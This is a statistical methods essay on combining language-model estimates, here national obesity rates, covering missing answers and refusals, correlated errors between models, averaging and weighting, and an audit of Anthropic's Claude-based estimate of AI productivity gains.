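The evidence on whether refusals depend on nationality is mixed. When Kashif and colleagues asked about people with mental health conditions, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models refused most often about political figures born in Russia, but many other models showed no such pattern. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), models that refused often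 for one country also refused often for the others.

Much of the evidence for uneven refusals comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. None of these studies asked a model from late 2026 for national statistics on a contested subject, so the charity would have to measure refusal rates by region and income itself.

Replies that state a lack of data may follow a different pattern. Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, asked Llama-3 8B for eight statistics about AI in each of 213 countries and territories. Only 11.4% of the replies gave a number or other fact, and 44.0% stated that the model had no data. Nearly all the rest discussed the subject without giving the figure. Of the 30 places with the most refusals, 18 were in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean.

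The pattern of non-answers is weak evidence of a bias against poorer countries. The questions were about 2025 and the model dates from 2024, so a non-answer was the correct response. The rankings are also unstable because they rest on only eight questions per country. Angola, for example, appears among both the most-refused and the most-answered countries. But if non-answers do cluster in poor countries, they will bias a worldwide average of obesity rates, because those rates vary with income.

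### Should the charity force an answer?

A prompt that forbids refusals would fill most of the gaps. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) used prompts that ranged from encouraging models to leave questions unanswered to forbidding it. Whoever writes the prompt therefore partly chooses the response rate. The drawback of forcing an answer is that readers can't tell a guess from any other estimate in the table.

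When a model is forced to answer questions it has declined, its answers are sometimes nearly worthless. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B was right on 53.8% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only 10.9% of those it first declined and was then made to answer. *JMed48k* (2026) gave GPT-5 medical exam questions without the images they referred to. When told to guess on the questions it had refused, GPT-5 got 25% right, compared with about 20% expected from random guessing.

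In other cases, a model refuses even though it has useful knowledge. Pipal and colleagues tested several prompts on 200 Chinese names, many of which both men and women use. Asking which gender a name is more commonly associated with produced many more answers than asking for the person's likely gender.

| Model | Names labelled | Accuracy | Accuracy of the added answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 100% | 94% → 55% | About 52% |
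| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% → 81% | 94% → 81% | About 75% |

The last column assumes that each model's accuracy on the names it had already labelled didn't change. On that assumption, Haiku's added answers were no better than coin flips, while Gemini's were fairly good. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) also found that models often decline moral reasoning questions, although they do better on these than on very hard science and mathematics questions.

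These tests score answers as right or wrong, but an estimate of an obesity rate can be slightly wrong and still useful. In the earlier test on published survey results, two models that had answered "unknown" every time were off by about 7 points when they had to give a figure.

The charity can avoid both a gap and an unmarked guess. One of the prompts in *I-CALM* (2026) tells the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know, and then give its best guess in the same reply. The charity could record both parts of the reply and compare the guesses with true rates for a few countries. If the guesses are off by 12 points on average and the regional averages by 8, it should use the regional averages.

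Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad replaced a question about the importance of God with one about "the role of God" because a model kept refusing the original. The new version had the noisiest answers of their ten questions, and the noise fell when they restored the original wording.

### Dropping, imputing, re-asking and switching

Every way of handling a gap relies on an assumption about the missing answers.

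| Method | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the country | Missing countries have the same average rate as the rest | The models skip Pacific islands with high rates |
| Impute from similar countries | Missing countries resemble the others in their region or income group | Within a region, the models skip the countries with the highest rates |
| Ask again | The failure was temporary, and a late answer is as good as an early one | The model refuses every time, or finally makes a wild guess |
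| Switch models | The replacement has similar errors | The replacement's figures run 6 points higher |

Dropping the countries for which the model gives no answer requires the data to be *missing completely at random*, which means that the gaps are unrelated to the values. Imputation requires only that the data be *missing at random*, which means that the gaps are unrelated to the values among countries with the same known characteristics. Sverchkov writes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that most adjustments for survey nonresponse make this weaker assumption and that it is often false in practice.

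In the North Carolina sample, White voters were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. Wrong labels caused 1.6 years of the error. The other 4.4 years came from the voters Haiku left unlabelled, because it skipped older Black voters more often than younger ones. Giving more weight to the Black voters it did label couldn't have corrected this, because they were younger on average than Black voters in the whole sample.

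Filling in the missing answers with pyethnicity's labels cut the error in the age gap to 0.1 years, but increased the error in the Democratic registration gap from 19 to 26 percentage points. A replacement model can remove the bias from missing answers and still add its own errors.

Imputed values contain no new information about the missing country, so the charity shouldn't count them as extra replies when it calculates a margin of error.

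Asking again works well when a reply was empty, but rarely when the model firmly refused. When Pipal and colleagues repeated their request for 200 voters at temperature zero, 101 of the 103 names that Haiku had left unlabelled stayed unlabelled. A higher temperature might eventually produce a number, but if a model declines 19 times and answers on the 20th, using that answer means selecting an unusual reply.

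Switching models resembles a proxy interview, in which a relative or carer answers for the person in the sample. AAPOR requires researchers to report proxies separately, and the charity should mark these figures too. It can also adjust for known differences between models. Suppose two models estimate 25% for a country and the third refuses to answer, but the third's estimates are 6 points higher than the other two wherever all three answer. Its missing estimate would probably have been about 31%, so the average should be 27%, not 25%. The adjustment fails if the gap between the third model and the others would have been unusually large or small for this country.

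## What does averaging remove, and what does it leave?

After dealing with missing answers, the charity has to combine up to 30 replies per country into one figure. Averaging shrinks the errors that differ between replies and keeps the ones they share. In published tests, models' errors are so similar that averaging ten models helps only about as much as averaging one to two independent ones. Adding the country figures into a total or multiplying estimates together can then make the shared errors much larger.

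### Interviewers and the answers they collect

In a survey, answers collected by the same interviewer tend to resemble one another. This increases the variance of the survey's average by the following factor:

variance inflation = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here *m* is the average number of interviews per interviewer, and the correlation measures how similar answers to the same interviewer are. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) reports that the correlation is typically below 0.02. With 50 interviews per interviewer, a correlation of 0.02 nearly doubles the variance, so a survey of 1,000 people is only as informative as 505 independent interviews. *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)*, from a University of Michigan survey guide, notes that textbook variance formulas usually omit this contribution.

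The same reasoning applies to models. If *k* models have equally variable errors, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r*, then:

number of independent models they are worth = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Error correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
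| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.6, ten models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding another 90 makes almost no difference. The invented variance components in the earlier charity example imply a correlation of about 0.67 between two models' single replies to the same prompt, so the charity's three models would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

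The charity needs true values to calculate *r*, because the formula uses the correlation between the models' errors. Similar answers alone don't show that errors are correlated, since two accurate models would also give similar answers. The formula leaves out any bias common to all countries, which adding models doesn't reduce.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports the test closest to direct estimation. Fifteen small and mid-sized models answered 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The paper measures errors in powers of ten, so an answer 100 times too high has an error of 2. Across questions, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between two answers from different models.

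Combining 30 answers from one model reduced the average error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79%. The models' random variation canceled as expected, but there was little of it. Raising the temperature made the answers more than four times as spread out, yet changed the error of a ten-answer average by about 1% at most.

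Letting the models discuss their answers did not help much either. After three rounds, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, and for most models, a majority of the team gave exactly the same number on at least half of the questions. The error they shared was practically unchanged. The charity shouldn't treat agreement that its models reach through discussion as evidence of accuracy.

These models had extended reasoning switched off, and none was a leading commercial model. However, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, their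 errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation could come from the human ratings used as the truth, since a mistaken human rating adds the same apparent error to every model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between three older models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. This figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Each error is a probability minus an outcome of 0 or 1, so two forecasters who always give probabilities close to 50% will both be about 0.5 too low when the event happens and 0.5 too high when it doesn't. Their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even if the forecasters have nothing else in common.

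Correlations are lower in two studies that score answers as right or wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how the two sentences in a pair relate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 15 models questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Study and task | Error correlation | Ten models are worth |
|---|---|---|
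| Fortuna and Bertalanič, Fermi questions, same model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, Fermi questions, different models | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Spiro, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, résumé ratings | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.38 | 2.3 |

An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. In a larger test, Chen found that all 67 models got the same 5.2% of mathematics problems wrong, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is imprecise because it is based on only 17 problems, but every model the charity could add might similarly get the same few countries wrong.

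Choosing models from different families protects less against shared errors than it seems to. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models both accept a false statement, reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the judgments were read another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

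How often two models make the same mistake depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation between their errors. Two models that each accept 20% of false statements would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.26 adds 4.2. Replacing one of the models with a less accurate one from another family could easily cancel the 1.6-point gain from the lower correlation.

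### Can a group beat its best member?

For squared errors, an exact formula connects a group's accuracy with its members':

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

Suppose the true obesity rate is 30% and three models estimate 24%, 27% and 36%. Their average is 29%, closer than any of them. If they estimate 20%, 22% and 24%, the average is 8 points too low and the best model is only 6 points too low. The average's error can't exceed the models' mean error, but it can easily exceed the best model's. Whether a study favours averaging therefore depends partly on which of these two errors it uses for comparison.

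Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, report some of the largest gains for numerical estimates. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation tasks, and combining answers lowered the average percentage error by up to 37 percentage points. But they compared the combined answers with a typical single answer, not with the best model's, and eight tasks are too few to show how well combining would work for 190 countries. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also found that combining ten forecasts was much more accurate than using one picked at random.

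Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues' *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) makes the strongest case for mixing models. The researchers, who work for a forecasting company, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models, and the best mix used four of them. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model but the hardest to replace, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading commercial models. The researchers chose and scored the mix on the same 113 questions, so its advantage may be smaller on new ones.

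Most comparisons with the best single model are less favourable to averaging. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of their models, and none was significantly better than a team made up entirely of the most accurate one. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a test of forecasts about new ventures, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the actual results. Combining the top three models or all 20 gave a lower correlation. Combining Gemini with only GPT-5 Mini gave 0.77, but the increase could be due to chance.

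In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Averaging repeated predictions from one of the newer models seems especially unhelpful. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tested predictions of households' economic behaviour. For Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaging two numerical predictions changed the error by less than 0.5%. Averaging 16 predictions improved a small model trained for the task by 12.6%, but the average was still less accurate than a single prediction from any of those three.

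However, the charity has no true obesity rates to check the models against, so it can't tell which one is best. Averaging protects it against picking a bad one. Covid case forecasts show this benefit, though they came from statistical models rather than language models. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the combined forecast had 66% of the error of a simple baseline and the best single model had 67%, so averaging did as well as choosing the best model in advance.

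The charity should still be selective about which models it averages. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average error of teams that each used only one of those models. Across all five-model mixtures, accuracy depended almost entirely on how accurate the members were. Three good models are therefore a safer choice than the same three plus seven weak ones.

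### Mean, median or logarithms?

Suppose four models estimate the number of weight-loss clinics in a city as 10, 12, 15 and 1,000.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 259 |
| Median | 13.5 |
| Average on a log scale | 36.6 |

To average on a log scale, the charity takes the logarithm of each answer, averages the logarithms and converts the average back. This gives the *geometric mean*, which is the same as multiplying the four answers and taking the fourth root. An answer ten times too high then cancels one ten times too low.

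If the 1,000 is a mistake, such as a count for the whole country, the median is the best choice because it would be the same even if that answer were a million. If the spread reflects real uncertainty, averaging on the log scale makes better use of all four answers. This suits quantities that could plausibly be anywhere from ten to ten thousand, but it doesn't work if any answer is zero. Obesity rates have a much narrower range, so the charity can use the mean or median for those.

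The geometric mean can be too low if the charity plans to add up many estimates. Suppose a city is equally likely to have 10 clinics or 1,000. The geometric mean is 100, but 200 such cities would have about 101,000 clinics, an average of 505 per city.

Studies disagree on whether the mean or the median is more accurate. In *AIA Forecaster*, the mean, the median and a mean without the highest and lowest answers performed about equally well. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined 15 models' forecasts on 94 questions and found the mean more accurate than the median. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) took the median of 30 answers from each model, and Fortuna and Bertalanič report that this greatly helped the weak models in that study but not the strongest.

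None of these methods removes an error that all the answers share. If every answer is double the true value, even the geometric mean will be double the true value.

### Giving accurate models more weight

If models' errors are unbiased and independent, a weighted average is most accurate when each model's weight is inversely proportional to its mean squared error. Suppose model A is typically off by 5 points and model B by 10. Model A then gets 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate is typically off by 4.5 points, compared with 5.6 for a simple average.

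If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, however, the 80/20 mix is typically off by 5.3 points, which is worse than using model A alone, and the best weight for model B is zero. At a correlation of 0.6, the best weight is slightly negative, because model B's answer is then most useful as a sign of the error both models share.

Weights like these can be very sensitive to small changes in the data. If the charity had true rates for 20 countries and measured a model's typical error as 5 points, that figure would be uncertain by about 0.8 points, so the charity couldn't reliably tell the model from one with a typical error of 5.5. If it also estimated the correlations between ten models, it would have to estimate 45 correlations from 20 countries. The resulting weights would fit those countries closely but might do badly on the other 170, a problem called *overfitting*.

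Douven guarded against this by learning the weights from 160 older questions and testing them on the 94 newer ones. The scores are average squared errors, so lower is better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Learned weights | 0.241 |

Nine of the 15 learned weights were negative. The weighted forecast beat the mean and every individual model, but it was only slightly better than answering 50% every time, so much of the gain may have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. It was closer to the outcome than the mean was on only 46 of the 94 questions.

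Other attempts gained less. Kohli found that weighting the panel's members by accuracy, or using a more complex method, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to correlated errors, even when the correct answers were used to set the weights. Chen trained a program to pick the best model for each question, but accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

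Weighting models by past accuracy can also favour those that memorised the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of Douven's 15 models on the main set of questions, many of which had been settled before its training data ended, but ninth on the newer questions. The charity can most easily get true rates for the countries whose rates a model is most likely to have memorised. Weights based on France and Japan could therefore favour the wrong model for Eritrea.

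### Totals, products and indices

The charity may want the number of obese adults in the world as well as a rate for each country. Suppose there are 100 countries with 10 million adults each, and each estimated rate is typically off by 5 percentage points, or 500,000 people. The total is typically off by 5 million if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but by 50 million if every country has the same error.

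Even a small correlation between countries' errors removes most of the benefit. The formula for interviewers applies again, with countries in place of interviews. If the correlation is 0.1, the variance of the total is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as large as with independent errors, and the typical error rises from 5 million to 16.5 million. The same applies to any total built from many model estimates, such as the economy-wide estimate that the AI company Anthropic has published.

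Countries also differ in size. In a country with a billion adults, a 5-point error is 50 million people, and the combined errors for dozens of small countries are too small to cancel it. The charity would improve its total most by checking the largest countries first, although this would do little to improve the estimate for a small country such as Tonga.

Errors in a product multiply. Suppose the charity estimates the cost of obesity by multiplying the number of adults, the obesity rate and the yearly cost per obese person. If all three are 20% too high, the result is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73 times the true cost. If the errors are independent and each is typically 20%, the result is typically off by about 35%.

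Breaking a question into parts can make an estimate worse. In one experiment, Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors needed for an answer and left the multiplication to a calculator. The share of answers wrong by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The calculator removed arithmetic mistakes, but the models had chosen the wrong factors or given them the wrong values.

An index combines different quantities into one score. Suppose the charity averages a country's rates of obesity, diabetes and high blood pressure. If each rate is typically off by 6 points, independently of the others, the average is typically off by 3.5 points. But if the models overstate all three by 6 points in poor countries, the average is off by the full 6. The index may also look more trustworthy, because the three rates will seem to rise and fall together more closely than they really do.

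A different problem is that estimates are squeezed towards the middle. All 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. When the true value was ten times as large, the typical estimate was only 3.3 to 6.2 times as large, depending on the model. This pattern explained only about 17% of the error shared by a model's answers to the same question, so correcting it would leave most of that error. Giarimpampa and colleagues found that the answers of simulated security experts similarly clustered around the middle of the scale.

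Suppose the true obesity rates in five countries are 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%, and the models' estimates are 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%. The average is 25% in both cases, and the countries are in the right order. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is halved, and the number of countries above 40% falls from one to zero. If the charity gives extra money to countries above 40%, none will qualify.

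### Subgroup errors that cancel

In polls of simulated respondents, a good total can hide bad parts. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (August 2025) compared a real poll of 1,500 US adults with the answers models gave in the role of each participant. Morris wrote the report for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in simulated ones doing badly.

The best model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated approval of Donald Trump at 39%, close to the poll's 42%. Its average error was 4 percentage points across all the answer options, but 8 points for racial and age groups. It overestimated disapproval of Trump among Black respondents, at 85% compared with 70% in the poll, and underestimated it among people in the "other race" category, at 40% compared with 60%.

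Some of these gaps could be due to chance, because the groups in the real poll are small. If about 180 of the 1,500 participants were Black, the 70% figure for them would have a margin of error of around 7 points, which is too small to explain a 15-point difference.

Large errors in small groups barely affect a national figure. If the estimate for a group that makes up 12% of the population is 15 points too high, an estimate for everyone else that is 2 points too low cancels the error almost exactly. Morris found the same kind of cancelling among individuals, with the model classifying about 20% of Trump's opponents as supporters and about 20% of his supporters as opponents.

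Research from outside the polling industry also finds that accuracy differs between groups and questions. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) simulated the 1,482 participants in a Chilean survey. Accuracy was highest on questions about trust in institutions, at above 90%, and the simulated answers matched real ones most closely for people aged 45 to 59. Two consultancies funded this working paper.

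The charity's estimates could fail in the same way if they were 6 points too high for women and 6 points too low for men in every country. The average for all adults would be about right, but a programme for women would receive too much money and one for men too little. To find such errors, the charity has to compare its estimates with true rates separately for each sex, region and income group.

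## What does an audit of a published pipeline show?

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory 2025), which combines more than 200,000 estimates by the company's own model, Claude, into an economy-wide total. Tamkin and McCrory calculated that the models of the time could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years if the whole economy adopted them. That would double the growth rate since 2019. They checked only one of the model's three kinds of estimate against outside data, and only for software work. A later Anthropic report shows that changing the rule for which tasks to count can raise the result from 1.8 to about 5 points.

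### From 100,000 chats to one number

Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Claude read each conversation and estimated how many hours a competent professional would need for the same work without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude. The researchers then took the median of the estimates for each task.

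They also needed to know how much each task matters to the economy. Claude estimated how many hours a week workers in each occupation spend on each of their tasks, and official statistics supplied employment and wages. The calculation was:

annual gain = (1 ÷ 10) × sum over all tasks of [occupation's share of US wages × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)]

For example, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Suppose this work takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, a saving of 80%, about the average in the sample. The logarithm of 90 ÷ 18 is 1.61, so the task adds 0.23 × 1.61 = 0.37 to the programmers' total. If programmers earned 1% of all US wages, the task would add 0.0037 to the national total and 0.04 percentage points to annual growth.

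The table assigns an error source to each step. The last column gives the likely effect on the 1.8 points, where the evidence suggests one.

| Step | Main error source | Evidence in the November report | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample Claude.ai chats | Frame coverage | None; the researchers say the sample is unrepresentative | Too high if users bring the tasks that suit Claude best; size unknown |
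| Match chats to O*NET tasks | Processing | None | Unknown |
| Estimate hours without AI | Measurement | Reworded prompts; 1,000 software tasks | Too high if the software result holds elsewhere; size unknown |
| Estimate minutes with AI | Measurement | None | Probably too high, because Claude can't see work outside the chat; size unknown |
| Take medians by task | Adjustment | A reason for the choice, but no test | Unknown |
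| Estimate shares of working time | Measurement | None | Unknown |
| Weight by wages | Adjustment | Official statistics from May 2024 | Probably small |
| Give unobserved tasks zero gain | Frame coverage | None | Too low, if AI helps with any of them |
| Assume universal use within ten years | Specification | A stated assumption | Too high as a forecast if adoption is slower, too low if AI improves |

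Some of the errors in the table raise the estimate and others lower it, and the size of most is unknown, so nobody can add them up to get a corrected figure or a margin of error.

### What agreement between prompts shows

Tamkin and McCrory tested several wordings of the question about how many hours a task would take without AI, such as "employee with appropriate skills" and "skilled professional", on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. On a log scale, the estimates from different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, so the wording had little effect on which tasks looked long or short.

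As with the obesity prompts, two prompts' estimates can be highly correlated but differ in level. If one prompt doubled every estimate from the other, the log-scale correlation would still be 1, but the estimated time for the programming task without AI would rise from 90 to 180 minutes, and its gain from 1.61 to 2.30. If every task had started with an 80% saving, the same doubling would raise the national figure from 1.8 to about 2.6 points a year.

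The test also can't reveal shared error, such as a tendency of Claude's to overestimate how long people take.

### The test on software tasks

The outside check used records from open-source software projects, which included both the developers' time estimates and the time they spent. The table shows how well different estimates matched the tracked times for 1,000 tasks.

| Who estimated | Rank correlation | Correlation on a log scale |
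|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Tamkin and McCrory describe Claude as only slightly worse than the developers. The rank correlations support this, but the log-scale correlations show a wider gap. When squared, they show that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in tracked times and Claude's for about 21%. The comparison puts Claude at a disadvantage, though, because it was given only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code.

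Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, so the differences between occupations may be larger than the published ones. For example, the published estimates are 2.0 hours for a typical management task and 0.3 to 0.5 hours for food preparation. Overall, Claude tended to overestimate. If it did the same for other kinds of work, the 1.8 points would be too high, but the report doesn't give the average size of the error.

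It isn't clear how far this test applies to the main pipeline, even for software. The test prompt asked for a number with no explanation, whereas in the pipeline Claude read a whole conversation and reasoned for a few sentences before it answered. The extra information may have improved its estimates, but the test can't confirm that. Software developers also account for only 19% of the estimated productivity gain. The rest comes from managers, marketing specialists, teachers and others, for whom the researchers had no tracked times.

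### Time that the chat doesn't show

Claude's estimate of the time users spent had no outside check. Claude was instructed to allow for relevant work outside the conversation, such as running code, but could only guess at this from the transcript. If someone spends 18 minutes in a chat and another 18 correcting the result, they have saved 60% of a 90-minute task, not 80%, and the log gain falls from 1.61 to 0.92.

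Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that the missing time may inflate their estimated savings, and note that randomised trials comparing people working with and without AI have typically found smaller savings. The table applies the savings they cite to the national figure, assuming for simplicity that every task the pipeline counts has the same saving.

| Time saved | Speed with AI | Implied annual gain (points) |
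|---|---|---|
| 80%, Claude's estimate | 5.0 times | 1.8 |
| 56% | 2.3 times | 0.9 |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 0.6 |
| 26% | 1.4 times | 0.3 |
| 14% | 1.2 times | 0.2 |

Because of the logarithm, halving the saving from 80% to 40% cuts the gain by about two-thirds. These trials covered particular jobs and often used older models, so their results can't be used to correct the estimate. They show that the estimate depends heavily on a quantity nobody measured.

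Taking medians limits the effect of Claude's occasional absurd answers, such as an estimate that a programming task would take a person years. It does not correct for checking time, which is missing from most conversations.

### Shares of the working week

The estimated shares of working time matter as much as the estimated savings, because the formula multiplies the two. If programmers spent 15% of their time writing code instead of 23%, that task's contribution would fall by about a third. Tamkin and McCrory report no comparison of these shares with time diaries or any other record of how people spend their working hours.

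After Claude estimated the hours for each task, the researchers rescaled them so that each occupation's hours added up to a full week. This can introduce error because, as the researchers acknowledge, O*NET's lists leave out much of what people do at work, such as maintaining relationships. If these unlisted activities take up 20% of the week and AI doesn't speed them up, rescaling the listed tasks to 100% would make every task's share, and the whole gain, 25% too large.

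### Which tasks count

Tamkin and McCrory assigned a gain of zero to tasks that appeared in too few conversations. They call this conservative, and it is for those tasks. This is as if the charity had entered an obesity rate of zero for every country where the models gave no answer.

For the tasks that did appear, the pipeline relied on a much bolder assumption, that the estimated saving applies to everyone in the US who does the task. Because of a privacy rule, a task needed at least 15 conversations to count. People presumably take a task to Claude when they expect it to help. A lawyer may use it for a routine contract but not for a difficult one, and the pipeline applies the saving from the routine contract to both.

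Some of the conversations weren't about work. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified a million Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and found that 46% were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal use. Tamkin and McCrory describe no step that separates these uses, so a student's homework could contribute to the estimated saving for a teacher's task.

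The estimate also depends heavily on the counting rule. Appel and colleagues' larger sample has a million conversations instead of 100,000, so many more rare tasks pass the threshold of 15 conversations. Counting all of them raises the estimate from 1.8 to roughly 5 points a year. The researchers instead required 200 conversations per task, a threshold they say in a footnote they chose because it reproduces the earlier 1.8.

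The new sample therefore doesn't independently confirm the old result. With the threshold held at 15, a larger sample keeps adding tasks, and each task adds a gain for the whole economy, so the estimate doesn't approach a fixed value as it normally would. Neither 1.8 nor 5 is clearly right, because the first leaves out rare uses of AI and the second depends on the assumption that every rare use will become universal.

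### The January 2026 revision

Appel and colleagues' main change was to allow for failed tasks. They had Claude judge whether each conversation had succeeded, then multiplied each task's gain by its success rate. Claude judged 67% of the Claude.ai conversations successful, and the estimate fell from 1.8 points to 1.2. They also analysed a million records from Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The success rate there was 49%, and the estimate fell from the same 1.8 points to 1.0.

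This revision addressed a specification error. The November prompt asked how long a professional would need to complete "the tasks done by the Assistant", which assumes every task was completed, but an economist needs to know the time saved on usable work. The revision did not change the estimated hours or the estimated shares of working time, and work outside the chat remained unseen.

It also added a new source of measurement error, since Claude was judging its own success. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts. They call the measure "directionally accurate", but we can't tell from that description how far the 67% might be from the true rate.

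Multiplying by the success rate may reduce the estimated gain too little, because it treats a failed attempt as adding no time. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes alone and 18 with Claude, for a log gain of ln(90/18) = 1.61. If a third of attempts fail and the worker then starts again without AI, the average time is 18 + 30 = 48 minutes, and the log gain is ln(90/48) = 0.63. Multiplying 1.61 by two-thirds gives 1.07. Appel and colleagues point out that their method makes more sense if a task has several parts and workers use AI only for the parts where it works.

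They then tested how the result depends on whether faster work on one task can make up for slower work on another. A teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. If tasks are *complements* (a job needs all of them), the slow ones limit the gain. If they are *substitutes*, workers can shift towards whatever AI speeds up most. The table shows results for both samples combined, except for the last row, which covers only Claude.ai.

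| Assumption changed | Annual gain (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks discounted | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Tasks are complements | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Tasks are complements, and failed tasks discounted | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Tasks are substitutes | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Every task with at least 15 chats counted | About 5 |

Correcting for failure removes 0.6 to 0.8 points by itself, but only about 0.1 when slow tasks already limit the gain. So an analyst can't measure each correction separately and subtract them all from 1.8 points.

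The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reported the revision as a change to a forecast. Tamkin and McCrory had said that their figure was not a prediction, because they held AI's abilities fixed for ten years and assumed universal use. Neither 1.8 nor 1.0 is therefore an estimate of expected growth.

### Later reports

Anthropic's next two reports on how people use Claude did not update the productivity figure, but they show why rerunning the pipeline would be difficult. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use had risen to 42% of Claude.ai conversations, and that coding was moving from the chat service to the API. A new estimate from chats alone could therefore change because the users and their tasks had changed, even if AI still saved as much time on each task.

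In June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI, and added a survey of about 9,700 users, 86% of whom reported that AI had made them faster. The survey covers AI use outside the chats, but it doesn't measure how much time people saved. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September study that McCrory also worked on, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three scenarios in which AI makes the US economy 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so these don't replace the earlier estimate. They treat tasks as complements, using the same numerical setting that produced 0.7 to 0.9 points in January, but they apply it across the whole economy rather than within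 each occupation. They note that some published estimates of this setting imply that tasks are complements, while others imply that they are substitutes.

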